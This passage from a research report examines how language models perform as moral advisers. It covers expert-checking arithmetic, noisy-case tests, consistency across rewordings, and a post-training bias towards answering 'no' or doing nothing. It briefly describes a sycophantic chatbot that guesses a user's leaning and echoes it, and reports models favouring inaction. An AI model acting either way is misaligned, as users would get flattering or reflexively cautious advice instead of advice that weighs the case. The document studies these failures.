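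The figures are evidence against his premise that anyone able to recognise an expert has no use for one. A checker who is right 70 per cent of the time could identify the better adviser after about 260 cases, and would then gain a lot by listening to that adviser. Even a checker who is right 90 per cent of the time would benefit from an equally good adviser. When the two agreed, they would be right about 99 per cent of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82), and when they disagreed, the checker would know to think again.

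The result is worse for someone whose judgement on a subject is worse than chance. Suppose Nora's brother is right about relationships only 40 per cent of the time. He would agree with the better adviser in 42 per cent of cases and with the weaker one in 48 per cent, so he would prefer the weaker adviser. People with mistaken views may then choose advisers who share them and become more confident because those advisers agree, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. This can happen even to people who are trying hard to find good advice.

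Counting agreements also favours advisers who copy the checker. An adviser who repeated all the checker's opinions would agree with her every time but be right only as often as she was. A sycophantic chatbot that guessed Nora's leaning from her message would have the same advantage.

Nora can learn more from the reasons an adviser gives. Nguyen describes an academic adviser, Scott, whose arguments repeatedly lead his student to give up a considered view and later find it naive. The student still relies on his own judgement, but he has evidence that Scott's is better. Cholbi himself suggests that non-experts can be suspicious of an adviser who contradicts herself, can't explain why she treats similar cases differently, or can't answer basic objections. Nora could notice any of these without knowing whether to tell Jess. Cholbi admits that advisers with opposing theories could pass all three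 checks equally well, so the checks are better at exposing bad advisers than at identifying the best one.

### Judging advice by what happens afterwards

In 2021, the philosopher Amber Riaz challenged the claim that moral advice can't be checked the way a car repair can, by seeing whether the car starts again. She proposed looking at what happens in people's lives after they take an adviser's advice, provided that nothing else significant changed. Onlookers can judge whether the advice was correct from what they know about the person and about how lives generally go. If the advice seems to have been correct in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation may be that the adviser has moral knowledge.

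This still takes some moral judgement, but Riaz argues that the judgement is too elementary to make the expert redundant. Someone who doesn't know how to mend a quarrel between two sisters might still be able to see, a year later, that they are happier for having talked. Riaz has in mind a close-knit community where people know a lot about one another's lives.

The check seems most useful when good advice and a better life usually go together. Riaz accepts that they often don't. An employee who reports fraud may do the right thing and lose her job for it, while an adviser who always recommended the comfortable option might have contented clients. The onlookers would also have to consider how the advice affects other people. If Nora kept quiet and kept her friend, her own life might go smoothly, but Jess would be tied to the lease.

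In a single case, luck can also hide how good the advice was. If Nora speaks, and Jess stops talking to her and moves in with Mark anyway, Nora may still have been right to speak. Over hundreds of cases, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, but what is right would still differ from what turns out pleasantly.

Even professional advisers may not find out enough about what happened after they gave their advice. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethicists can become experts, but their working conditions affect whether they get adequate feedback. A chatbot's developer usually learns even less about what Nora did next. The developer could ask users months later how things had turned out, though people with a grievance or a good outcome might be more likely to reply.

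### Testing an AI system on thousands of cases

A language model can answer 4,300 dilemmas, which no human adviser would do. This removes one of the obstacles in the illustration, the shortage of cases. But someone still has to judge the answers, and at ten minutes each, that would take one person more than 700 hours.

Researchers could divide the work and pool the results. If 101 people were each right 55 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 84 per cent of the time. A checker that reliable would need only about 80 cases to tell the two advisers apart. The credentials problem is therefore smaller for an AI system, because many mediocre judges can examine it together.

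But people who grew up in the same society often make the same moral mistakes, and models learn from what those people have written. If the panel and the model share a prejudice, the panel will mark the model's prejudiced answers as correct. Adding people or cases can reduce random error, but it will not remove errors that everyone shares. The result also applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested, so a developer who replaces that version has to test again.

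Testing a system on thousands of cases is more useful for finding failures that people with different moral views would all recognise. Researchers can look for replies that ignore the lease, contradict themselves or recommend cruelty, and measure how often they occur. Nora could not learn how common such failures are from a few conversations, however sensible the replies seemed.

Certifying that a model judges contested questions better than its users is much harder. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that ethics has nothing like an eye exam to show whose moral judgment is faulty. Nguyen distinguishes having good private reasons to trust an adviser from having a credential that everyone accepts. Nora might have good reason to trust a chatbot if she had often corrected her views because of its arguments. That wouldn't persuade her brother, who would choose different test cases and people to mark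 them. They might both accept a certificate that the chatbot reasons carefully and stays within the range of reasonable views, but the certificate wouldn't settle which of them is right about Mark.

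## How well models reason about a single case

Researchers would have to examine a chatbot's reasoning to certify that it reasons carefully, but for years most of them examined its verdicts, which are easier to mark.

### Why matching people's verdicts proves little

Jiang and colleagues made an early attempt to teach a machine people's moral verdicts by training a model, Delphi, on crowd workers' judgements. Kilov and colleagues accept that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but they don't think this amounts to moral reasoning. They compare it to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. The program would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would say it understood maths. Kilov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, in which language models earned "superhuman"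 scores on ethics tests while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Albrecht and colleagues could reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. The number of such papers had doubled about every 14 months, but few of them looked beyond the verdict:

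| What the researchers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked the model for a verdict | 68 |
| Compared the verdict with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested how well the model picked out or weighed morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether the model could tell when it needed more information | 3 |
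| Checked whether the stated justification really lay behind the verdict | 0 |

The zero in the last row matters a good deal for an adviser. If a chatbot tells Nora to speak up because of the lease, she will assume that the lease affected its answer. Researchers could check by deleting the lease from her message. If the model still recommended speaking before the end of the month and gave another reason, the lease probably had little effect on the original answer.

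Snoswell and colleagues mainly object to the test cases. The writer of a typical case picks out the few facts that matter, describes them in words like "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking what to do. Snoswell and colleagues call this "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

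This complaint applies more to AI systems that act on their own than to advisers, since people who ask for advice pick out some of the relevant facts themselves. Nora mentioned the lease because she suspected it was important. But she would also have included irrelevant details, such as the bar and what Mark was wearing, and she could easily have left out something relevant that Jess once told her. An adviser that can handle only cases where the relevant facts have already been picked out would rely on Nora to know what matters.

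### Three difficulties and a strange family

In their *Nature* roadmap, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors identify three difficulties that a better test would have to overcome. They call the first the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) explains that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

The second difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral decision and affect one another. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A model has to identify which details matter and how one can change the significance of another.

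The third problem is moral pluralism, since norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues think that models used worldwide need a new standard, and according to UAB Reporter they suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Better test questions won't solve this problem, because people first have to decide which answers to accept.

For the other two difficulties, they recommend combining adversarial tests, which are meant to expose a model that is only imitating, with confirmatory tests, which are meant to find positive evidence of competence. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. A case like this would arise if a man donated sperm so that his father and his father's second wife could have a baby. He would be the baby's genetic father and, as the family sees it, the baby's half-brother.

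Few people have discussed such a case, so a model can't rely much on remembered commentary. The story also sounds like incest, so a model that judges by resemblance might condemn it, even though no relatives have had sex and the donor is not related to the woman whose egg he fertilises. A competent adviser would see that the usual objections to incest don't apply, and would ask instead about things such as whether the son feels free to refuse and what the family will tell the child.

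The tester can then change one detail at a time:

| Change to the case | What a competent model should do |
|---|---|
| The clinic appointment moves from Monday to Tuesday | Give the same answer |
| The father threatens to disinherit his son unless he donates | Object to the pressure |
| The egg comes from the donor's sister | Raise the genetic risk that was absent before |
| The question becomes multiple choice | Give the same answer |

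The last change is included because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in different formats. A model that never changes its answer could pass the first and last tests, and one that changes its answer after any edit could pass the middle two. Passing all four would be good evidence that the model was responding to the reasons in this case. Developers may train on the case once it is published, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

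### Twelve tidy cases and twelve noisy ones

Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, assigning them weights that add up to 100, explaining why each matters, reaching a conclusion, and saying what further information would help. They tested GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta and DeepSeek V3.

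Kilov and colleagues' first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. In one, Emma, a reviewer, has to decide whether to criticise a potentially harmful product and risk her relationship with the company that makes it. Twenty-two people recruited online answered the same questions, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then judged which of two answers was better at each task.

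No model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and each model did better on at least one. GPT-4o did better on four.

In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the stories to remove morally loaded language, and the finished cases were full of irrelevant detail. They also added answers from professional philosophers, again choosing the best one for each case.

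In one of the new cases, a man named Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height, along with three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him although he is a stranger. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never uses the word "neglect", but a good adviser would notice that the children may need help and that the family may simply be poor.

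The models found this harder. Kilov and colleagues report each model's performance as a score on a logarithmic scale, which can be converted into the percentage of comparisons with the human answers that the model would be expected to win. For the first task, identifying the relevant features, the significant differences work out as follows:

| Model | Published cases | New, noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
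| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. They had most difficulty at the start, where a mistake affects everything that follows. An adviser that missed an important feature could still write well about a minor one.

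Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. That warning seems right, but the experiments can't show that irrelevant details caused the drop. The second set of cases was also new to the models and free of loaded language, and its assessors were mostly British rather than mostly North American. To isolate the effect of the irrelevant details, the same assessors would have to compare answers to the same cases with and without them.

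The human answers also had an advantage because they were the best of several, while each model's answer was its first attempt. Even Claude, which did worst, would have won about two in five comparisons against these selected answers, and a typical person might have done less well.

The assessors' judgement is another weak point. On average, 73 per cent of them agreed on the better answer in the second experiment. With eight or nine people judging each pair, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64 per cent, so their agreement was real but modest. They rated the philosophers no higher than the other people. Training in moral philosophy may not help with cases like Ethan's, or it may help and the assessors couldn't tell, which is what Cholbi's credentials problem would predict.

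### A bad smell before the question

Morally irrelevant details can also affect a model's verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on experiments on people. In some of these, shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute what such experiments prove about human character, but the same kind of test is easy to run on a model.

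Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their ordinary duties. They then added a story before a moral question and measured how the answer changed.

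One set of questions offered two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each option and calculated the share that went to the action that followed a moral rule:

share = p(follows the rule) ÷ [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

For example, if a model gave "help" a probability of 0.6 and "ignore" 0.2, the share for "help" would be 0.75. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, which have three or four billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

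Unpleasant stories lowered the share for all four models when the right answer was obvious. Llama's fell by more than 30 per cent on average, the figure Shaw and colleagues give in their summary. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's share, so much of the drop came from having any story at all. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop from an unpleasant one was a little over 10 per cent.

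GPT-4.1, the only large model, was much steadier. Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge 500 everyday actions and 250 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Unpleasant stories generally made the small models more disapproving, but GPT-4.1's judgements did not change significantly in either set.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to the stories. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood after trouble with a roommate, and about what they might do as a result.

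Nora wants advice on what she should do, but in making this mistake the model would be predicting what someone in her mood would probably do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the training text may be responsible, since people often tell stories about bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. If so, a model that has learned to continue such stories plausibly has also learned to accept the excuse.

Calling a detail irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, as Shaw and colleagues acknowledge. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several features that change people's moral judgements, including how an outcome is described, how emotional the situation is and how closely the people in it are related. The wording of an outcome shouldn't matter, but Nora owes more to Jess than to an acquaintance, so a model that changed its advice when Jess became a stranger could be reasoning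 well. The foul smells are a fairer test because hardly anyone would argue that they should affect a moral judgement.

### A thousand cases with newer models

The most encouraging result comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers who found the problem with noisy cases. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases covering five kinds of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, singly and in pairs. The cases are spread evenly over four settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

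They tested eight models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case, first without noise and then with it. The noise was the stories Shaw and colleagues had used, irrelevant details added to the case, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant.

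Marking so many lists by hand would be slow, and using another language model as the marker would assume it already had the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues instead compared the lists each model gave with and without noise. They reasoned that if a model can pick out what matters, the two lists should mean much the same. They used software that converts each text into a long string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and calculated how close the two lists were. Identical meanings would score 1.

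To see what a bad score looked like, they also compared each model's lists for pairs of unrelated cases. These baseline scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The lists for the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model scored well above its own baseline under every type of noise. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the baseline in several conditions, so the method can detect at least a severe failure.

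Noise often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly a change of format, as when a model splits one point into two, but they concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral difference.

An invented example suggests that this concession matters. Suppose a model lists five features of Nora's case. After some noise, four of them reappear in slightly different words and score 0.9 each, but the lease is missing, and the closest feature on the new list scores only 0.6. The average is (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 5, or 0.84, which is well within the eight models' range. A model could therefore drop the most important fact in the case and still look stable.

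A model could also score well by answering every case with a generic list, such as "honesty, harm, consent and fairness", because noise would never change its answer. Kilov and colleagues recognise this, and rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on cases without noise. It is also somewhat reassuring that no model had a floor near 1, which is what writing the same list for every case would produce.

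### Why the studies disagree

According to MINT, tests of moral competence each define it differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. The three studies of noise illustrate this well:

| | Twelve noisy cases | Irrelevant stories | MORPH-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six from 2024 and early 2025 | Three small ones and GPT-4.1 | Eight newer ones |
| The model's task | Identify features, weigh them and reach a conclusion | Choose or state a verdict, mostly without reasoning first | List the relevant features after extended reasoning |
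| Compared with | The best human answers | The same model without the story | The same model without the noise |
| Result | Three of the six were worse than people at finding features | Verdicts shifted, mainly in the small models | Lists kept much the same meaning |

The newer models may be better. They also had time to reason, and reasoning reduced the effect of the stories in Shaw and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments usually allowed only a few characters for an answer, and a person who had to reply that quickly might also be easier to distract.

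But a single model could produce all of these results. It might list the lease, Jess's wish to know and Nora's dislike of Mark whether or not Nora's message began by mentioning a smelly bar, yet give the lease less weight after reading about the smell. Its list would then look stable in MORPH-1K even though its verdict changed. A model could also produce the same list every time and still do worse than a person because the list always left out the same consideration.

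There is now fair evidence that large models from 2026, given time to reason, still follow a case when someone adds irrelevant material. There is less evidence that they give each feature the right weight. Researchers could learn more by having the MORPH-1K models give verdicts as well as lists, and by asking people to compare those lists with human ones.

Both would still test only what Lazar calls analytical competence. Kilov and colleagues warn against using their results to predict how a model will behave in practice.

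### Marking the reasoning against a list

Another approach is to mark a model's answers against criteria written by experts. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) uses an average of about 23 criteria for each case. It is meant to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance, so it tests how a model reasons and whether it can reason from more than one moral outlook.

For Nora's case, the experts might require an answer to mention that the lease will tie Jess to Mark, that Nora could have mistaken someone else for Mark, and that she could give him a chance to confess first. They might also penalise an answer that encouraged her to humiliate him. Scoring answers this way is much more informative than a verdict, because a developer could see, for instance, that a model nearly always mentions honesty but rarely considers that the user might have misread the situation.

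The total score is harder to interpret. A model that met 15 of the 23 criteria, or 65 per cent, would be doing very well if thoughtful people usually met 10, but would have a long way to go if they usually met 20. Kilov and colleagues count MoReBench among the studies that have made researchers more pessimistic about models, but without scores for people who answered the same cases, neither a pessimistic nor an optimistic reading has much support. A high score would be just as hard to interpret, since an easy list of criteria would also produce one.

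A checklist also rewards thoroughness, which doesn't always make advice good. A friend who said only "She's about to sign a lease, and she told you she'd want to know" might meet two of the 23 criteria but still give Nora what she needed. A model that mentioned all 23 could bury the lease in the middle of a long answer. When a model's answer omits a point, the model may have failed to identify it or left it out as too minor. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by asking the model to write its own criteria and comparing them with the experts'.

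*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes doing without a human baseline and measuring whether a model's judgements meet structural conditions that any coherent set of judgements would have to meet. That would avoid the cost of collecting human answers and the difficulty of choosing which humans to ask. But the results wouldn't help Nora decide whether to ask the chatbot or her sister, because they wouldn't compare models with people.

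### Knowing what is missing

Sometimes the best reply to a moral question is to ask for more information. Nora doesn't say whether Jess and Mark have agreed to see other people, or how sure she is that it was Mark. An adviser that gave a verdict without asking could reason perfectly from what she wrote and still be wrong.

Only three of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether models recognise this. The clearest example is ClarifyDelphi, a 2023 system that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to ask clarifying questions about moral situations. Snoswell and colleagues think such tests are rare because most experiments give the model a fixed case and allow only one reply, so it never gets answers to its questions.

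Models do quite well at identifying missing information. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, four of the six models were better than people at naming further information that would help, and Gemini 1.5 Flash kept an advantage on the noisy cases even though it was worse at finding the relevant features. Perhaps thinking of generally useful questions is easier than noticing what is important in a particular story.

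But the models in those experiments were instructed to name missing information, and Nora's message wouldn't include that instruction. A good adviser would have to decide unprompted that the missing information was important enough to ask about before answering, and then change its advice if Nora replied that Jess and Mark had an open relationship. A model that asked about this but recommended telling Jess regardless of Nora's reply would have learned to ask questions as careful advisers do, but not to use the answers.

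## Whether models give the same answer to the same question

An adviser that asks the right questions is still little use to Nora if it would tell her on Monday to speak and on Tuesday to keep quiet. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others, starting a new conversation each time. They report in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) that some replies argued for the sacrifice and others against it.

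Krügel and colleagues then showed people one of six replies, three from each side, before asking them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. People found the sacrifice more acceptable if the reply had argued for it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority's judgement. Attributing the reply to ChatGPT rather than to a "moral advisor" made little difference. Eighty per cent said they would have judged the same without the advice, but the judgements people said they would have made without it also varied with the advice they had read.

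The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so its results describe fairly attentive readers. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up this study with 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it did not influence every kind of decision.

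Krügel and colleagues varied the wording of their question, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT would contradict itself if asked twice in exactly the same words. In 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues proposed SaGE, a score for how well a model's answers to paraphrased moral questions agree in meaning, and reported that even the best models of the time gave inconsistent answers. But in the same year, Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

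A model's advice can change because of random sampling, or because someone rewords the message without changing the facts or the question. It can also change with the framing, meaning what will happen if Nora does nothing, or which outcome a "yes" stands for. In this report, random variation is a failure of consistency, and sensitivity to irrelevant wording or framing is a failure of robustness. Many researchers call both failures inconsistency.

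### Asking again in the same words

Scherrer and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models clear and ambiguous moral dilemmas, repeating each one several times and in several wordings. Most models settled on the commonsense choice in the clear cases, but most gave mixed answers in the ambiguous ones.

If a model recommended telling Jess in 80 per cent of its replies to Nora's message, two people who sent that message would get the same advice 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The developer could make the advice more consistent by having the software draft five replies and send one that agrees with the majority. The majority would recommend telling Jess 94 per cent of the time, and two users would then get the same advice 89 per cent of the time.

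| Replies that recommend telling Jess | Two single replies agree | Majority of five recommends telling her | Two majorities of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% |

Voting helps much less when a model's replies are almost evenly split. If 60 per cent of them recommended telling Jess, the software would need about 65 drafts for the majority to recommend it 95 per cent of the time.

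These figures are relevant to Lazar's question of whether the single reply or the majority is the model's real answer. The majority is better evidence of what the model has learned about friendship, since any one reply may be a fluke. But an assessment of the chatbot as an adviser should count single replies, because users see only one, unless the product generates several replies and gives the majority answer.

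One could also treat the 80–20 split itself as the model's view. The most informative reply would then be that the model leans towards telling Jess but often gives the opposite answer. That reply would help Nora if the split reflected the strength of the reasons on each side, but would mislead her if it reflected only how often people on the internet have given each answer.

Voting also can't remove a bias caused by the wording of the prompt, however many drafts are used. If something in Nora's wording tilts the model towards silence, it affects every draft, because they all respond to the same prompt.

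### Asking in different words

Oh and Demberg found that relabelling two cases was enough to shift models' responses. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options affected the answers. If a model tends to favour the option with a certain label, researchers who never swap the labels will mistake that bias for a moral preference.

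Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models stick to one moral outlook when the wording changes. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a woman with dementia who keeps asking where her dead husband is. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three for each of three outlooks (duty-based, utilitarian and virtue ethics), which suggested the outlook without naming it. They gave all 36 prompts to three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With help from Google's Gemini, they translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions between replies to the same scenario under the same outlook.

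Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of "up to 78%". That figure comes from the duty-based prompts about the woman with dementia, where they found a conflict in seven of nine pairs of replies. Across all the scenarios and outlooks, their results for individual models add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. Nine of the conflicts came from duty-based prompts, seven from utilitarian prompts and three from virtue-based prompts.

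Even 18 per cent may be too high, because the prompts differ in more than wording. One says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and asks whether this is morally correct. Another says that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and asks whether that is morally correct. A thoughtful person might well answer these two differently, because they ask about opposite actions and stress different duties.

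Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. Llama answered the first prompt by saying that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences. It answered the second by saying that the decision depended on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions are not identical, but many people would accept both. A pair of replies about library funding conflicts more clearly. One required money to be shared evenly between branches, and the other allowed that favouring the busiest branches might be justified. The study shows that small models can give conflicting answers, but it provides little evidence of how often a large one would.

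### The pull towards "no" and towards doing nothing

The evidence on framing is better, partly because it includes a comparison with people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines two biases that are easy to confuse. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, even when doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in two versions of a case. The other is a preference for answering "no".

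Nora's problem can show the difference. In the ordinary version, Jess will hear nothing unless Nora tells her. In the other version, Nora has already scheduled a message to Jess, which will go out at eight tomorrow morning unless Nora cancels it.

| If Nora does nothing | Question | If the adviser answers "no" and Nora follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Jess hears nothing | Should Nora tell Jess? | Jess doesn't find out |
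| Jess hears nothing | Should Nora keep quiet? | Jess finds out |
| Jess gets the message | Should Nora cancel it? | Jess finds out |
| Jess gets the message | Should Nora let it go? | Jess doesn't find out |

An adviser that thought Jess ought to know would answer yes, no, no, yes. One that only favoured Nora doing nothing would answer no, yes, no, yes, and one that favoured the word "no" would answer no to all four questions.

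Cheung and colleagues first compared a representative sample of 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, both people and models tended to favour inaction, the models more strongly. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models' stronger preference for inaction held whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so respect for rules doesn't explain it.

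The models were also more altruistic than people, but this too depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

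A second study, with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, found the same omission bias and also a bias towards answering "no". A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum and found both biases again. In the Reddit cases, rewording the question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" shifted people's judgements by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported no such bias in GPT-4o, but in the Reddit cases even the least affected model's judgements shifted about twice as much as people's.

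Cheung and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible. In their fourth study they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias, while the version adjusted to work as a chatbot showed both strongly. The third version, Centaur, also showed neither, although other researchers had trained it further on about 10 million responses from people in psychology experiments (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 2025). Further training therefore doesn't always produce the biases. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and can't show which part of chatbot training produced them.

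Developers may introduce such a bias without noticing because they often adjust a model towards the replies that people rate highly, and people usually rate one exchange at a time. "No, don't tell her yet" and "No, don't cancel the message" each seem prudent, and a rater who sees only one has no reason to mark it down. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases, and that developers need the systematic tests psychologists use.

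### Two hundred dilemmas, each asked twice

In *OMIT the Action*, a larger study of newer models, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write two versions of each of the 680 ambiguous dilemmas in Scherrer and colleagues' collection. In one version of a dilemma, for example, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly will do so if you tell him to. In the other, the friend will kill it unless you stop him. Answering "no" therefore leaves the deer suffering in the first version but ends its suffering in the second.

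They kept the 218 dilemmas that seemed most contested. To find them, they had GPT-4.1 mini answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist, who asks what nobody could reasonably reject. A dilemma stayed in if at least one of these personas favoured one outcome in both versions and at least one other favoured the opposite outcome in both. Then 13 models, without personas, answered both versions with a bare yes or no. The table gives nine of them, with the result to expect from tossing a coin:

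| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |

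In each of the three families where Lee and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one, the larger model answered "no" to both versions of a question less often. But a model that rarely answers "no" twice isn't necessarily robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely did so, but in almost a quarter of the cases it recommended intervening regardless of what would happen otherwise.

These are also unusually hard cases. On a random sample from all the usable dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both only 8 per cent of the time. And the models had to answer without reasoning first. When Lee and colleagues let the eight models in their main experiment think step by step, the average rate of "no" to both fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The rate of "yes" to both rose from 6 to 14 per cent, which offset part of the improvement, but the share of consistent pairs still rose from 64 to 72 per cent.

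The order of the reasoning affected the answers. When a model had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, double "no" answers rose to 40 per cent. Lee and colleagues think that a model that commits to an answer early may then rationalise inaction. On this evidence, a chatbot that gives its verdict before its reasons might be less consistent than one that works through the reasons first.

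Lee and colleagues call a double "no" omission bias, but they always worded the question so that "no" meant doing nothing. Their figures therefore can't separate a preference for inaction from the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. They would need to ask all four questions in Nora's table to tell the two apart.

Some double "no" answers may also be principled. Someone who thinks it isn't her place to direct her friend could decline both to ask for the deer's death and to prevent it. That defence is harder to make when Nora has written the message herself. If it is wrong to tell Jess, Nora should cancel the message, and it hardly matters that her phone will send it automatically.

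### How steady people are

People would not be fully consistent on these tests either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas, such as the trolley cases, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

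Haste doesn't seem to explain the effects. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion about it before the experiment, were just as susceptible.

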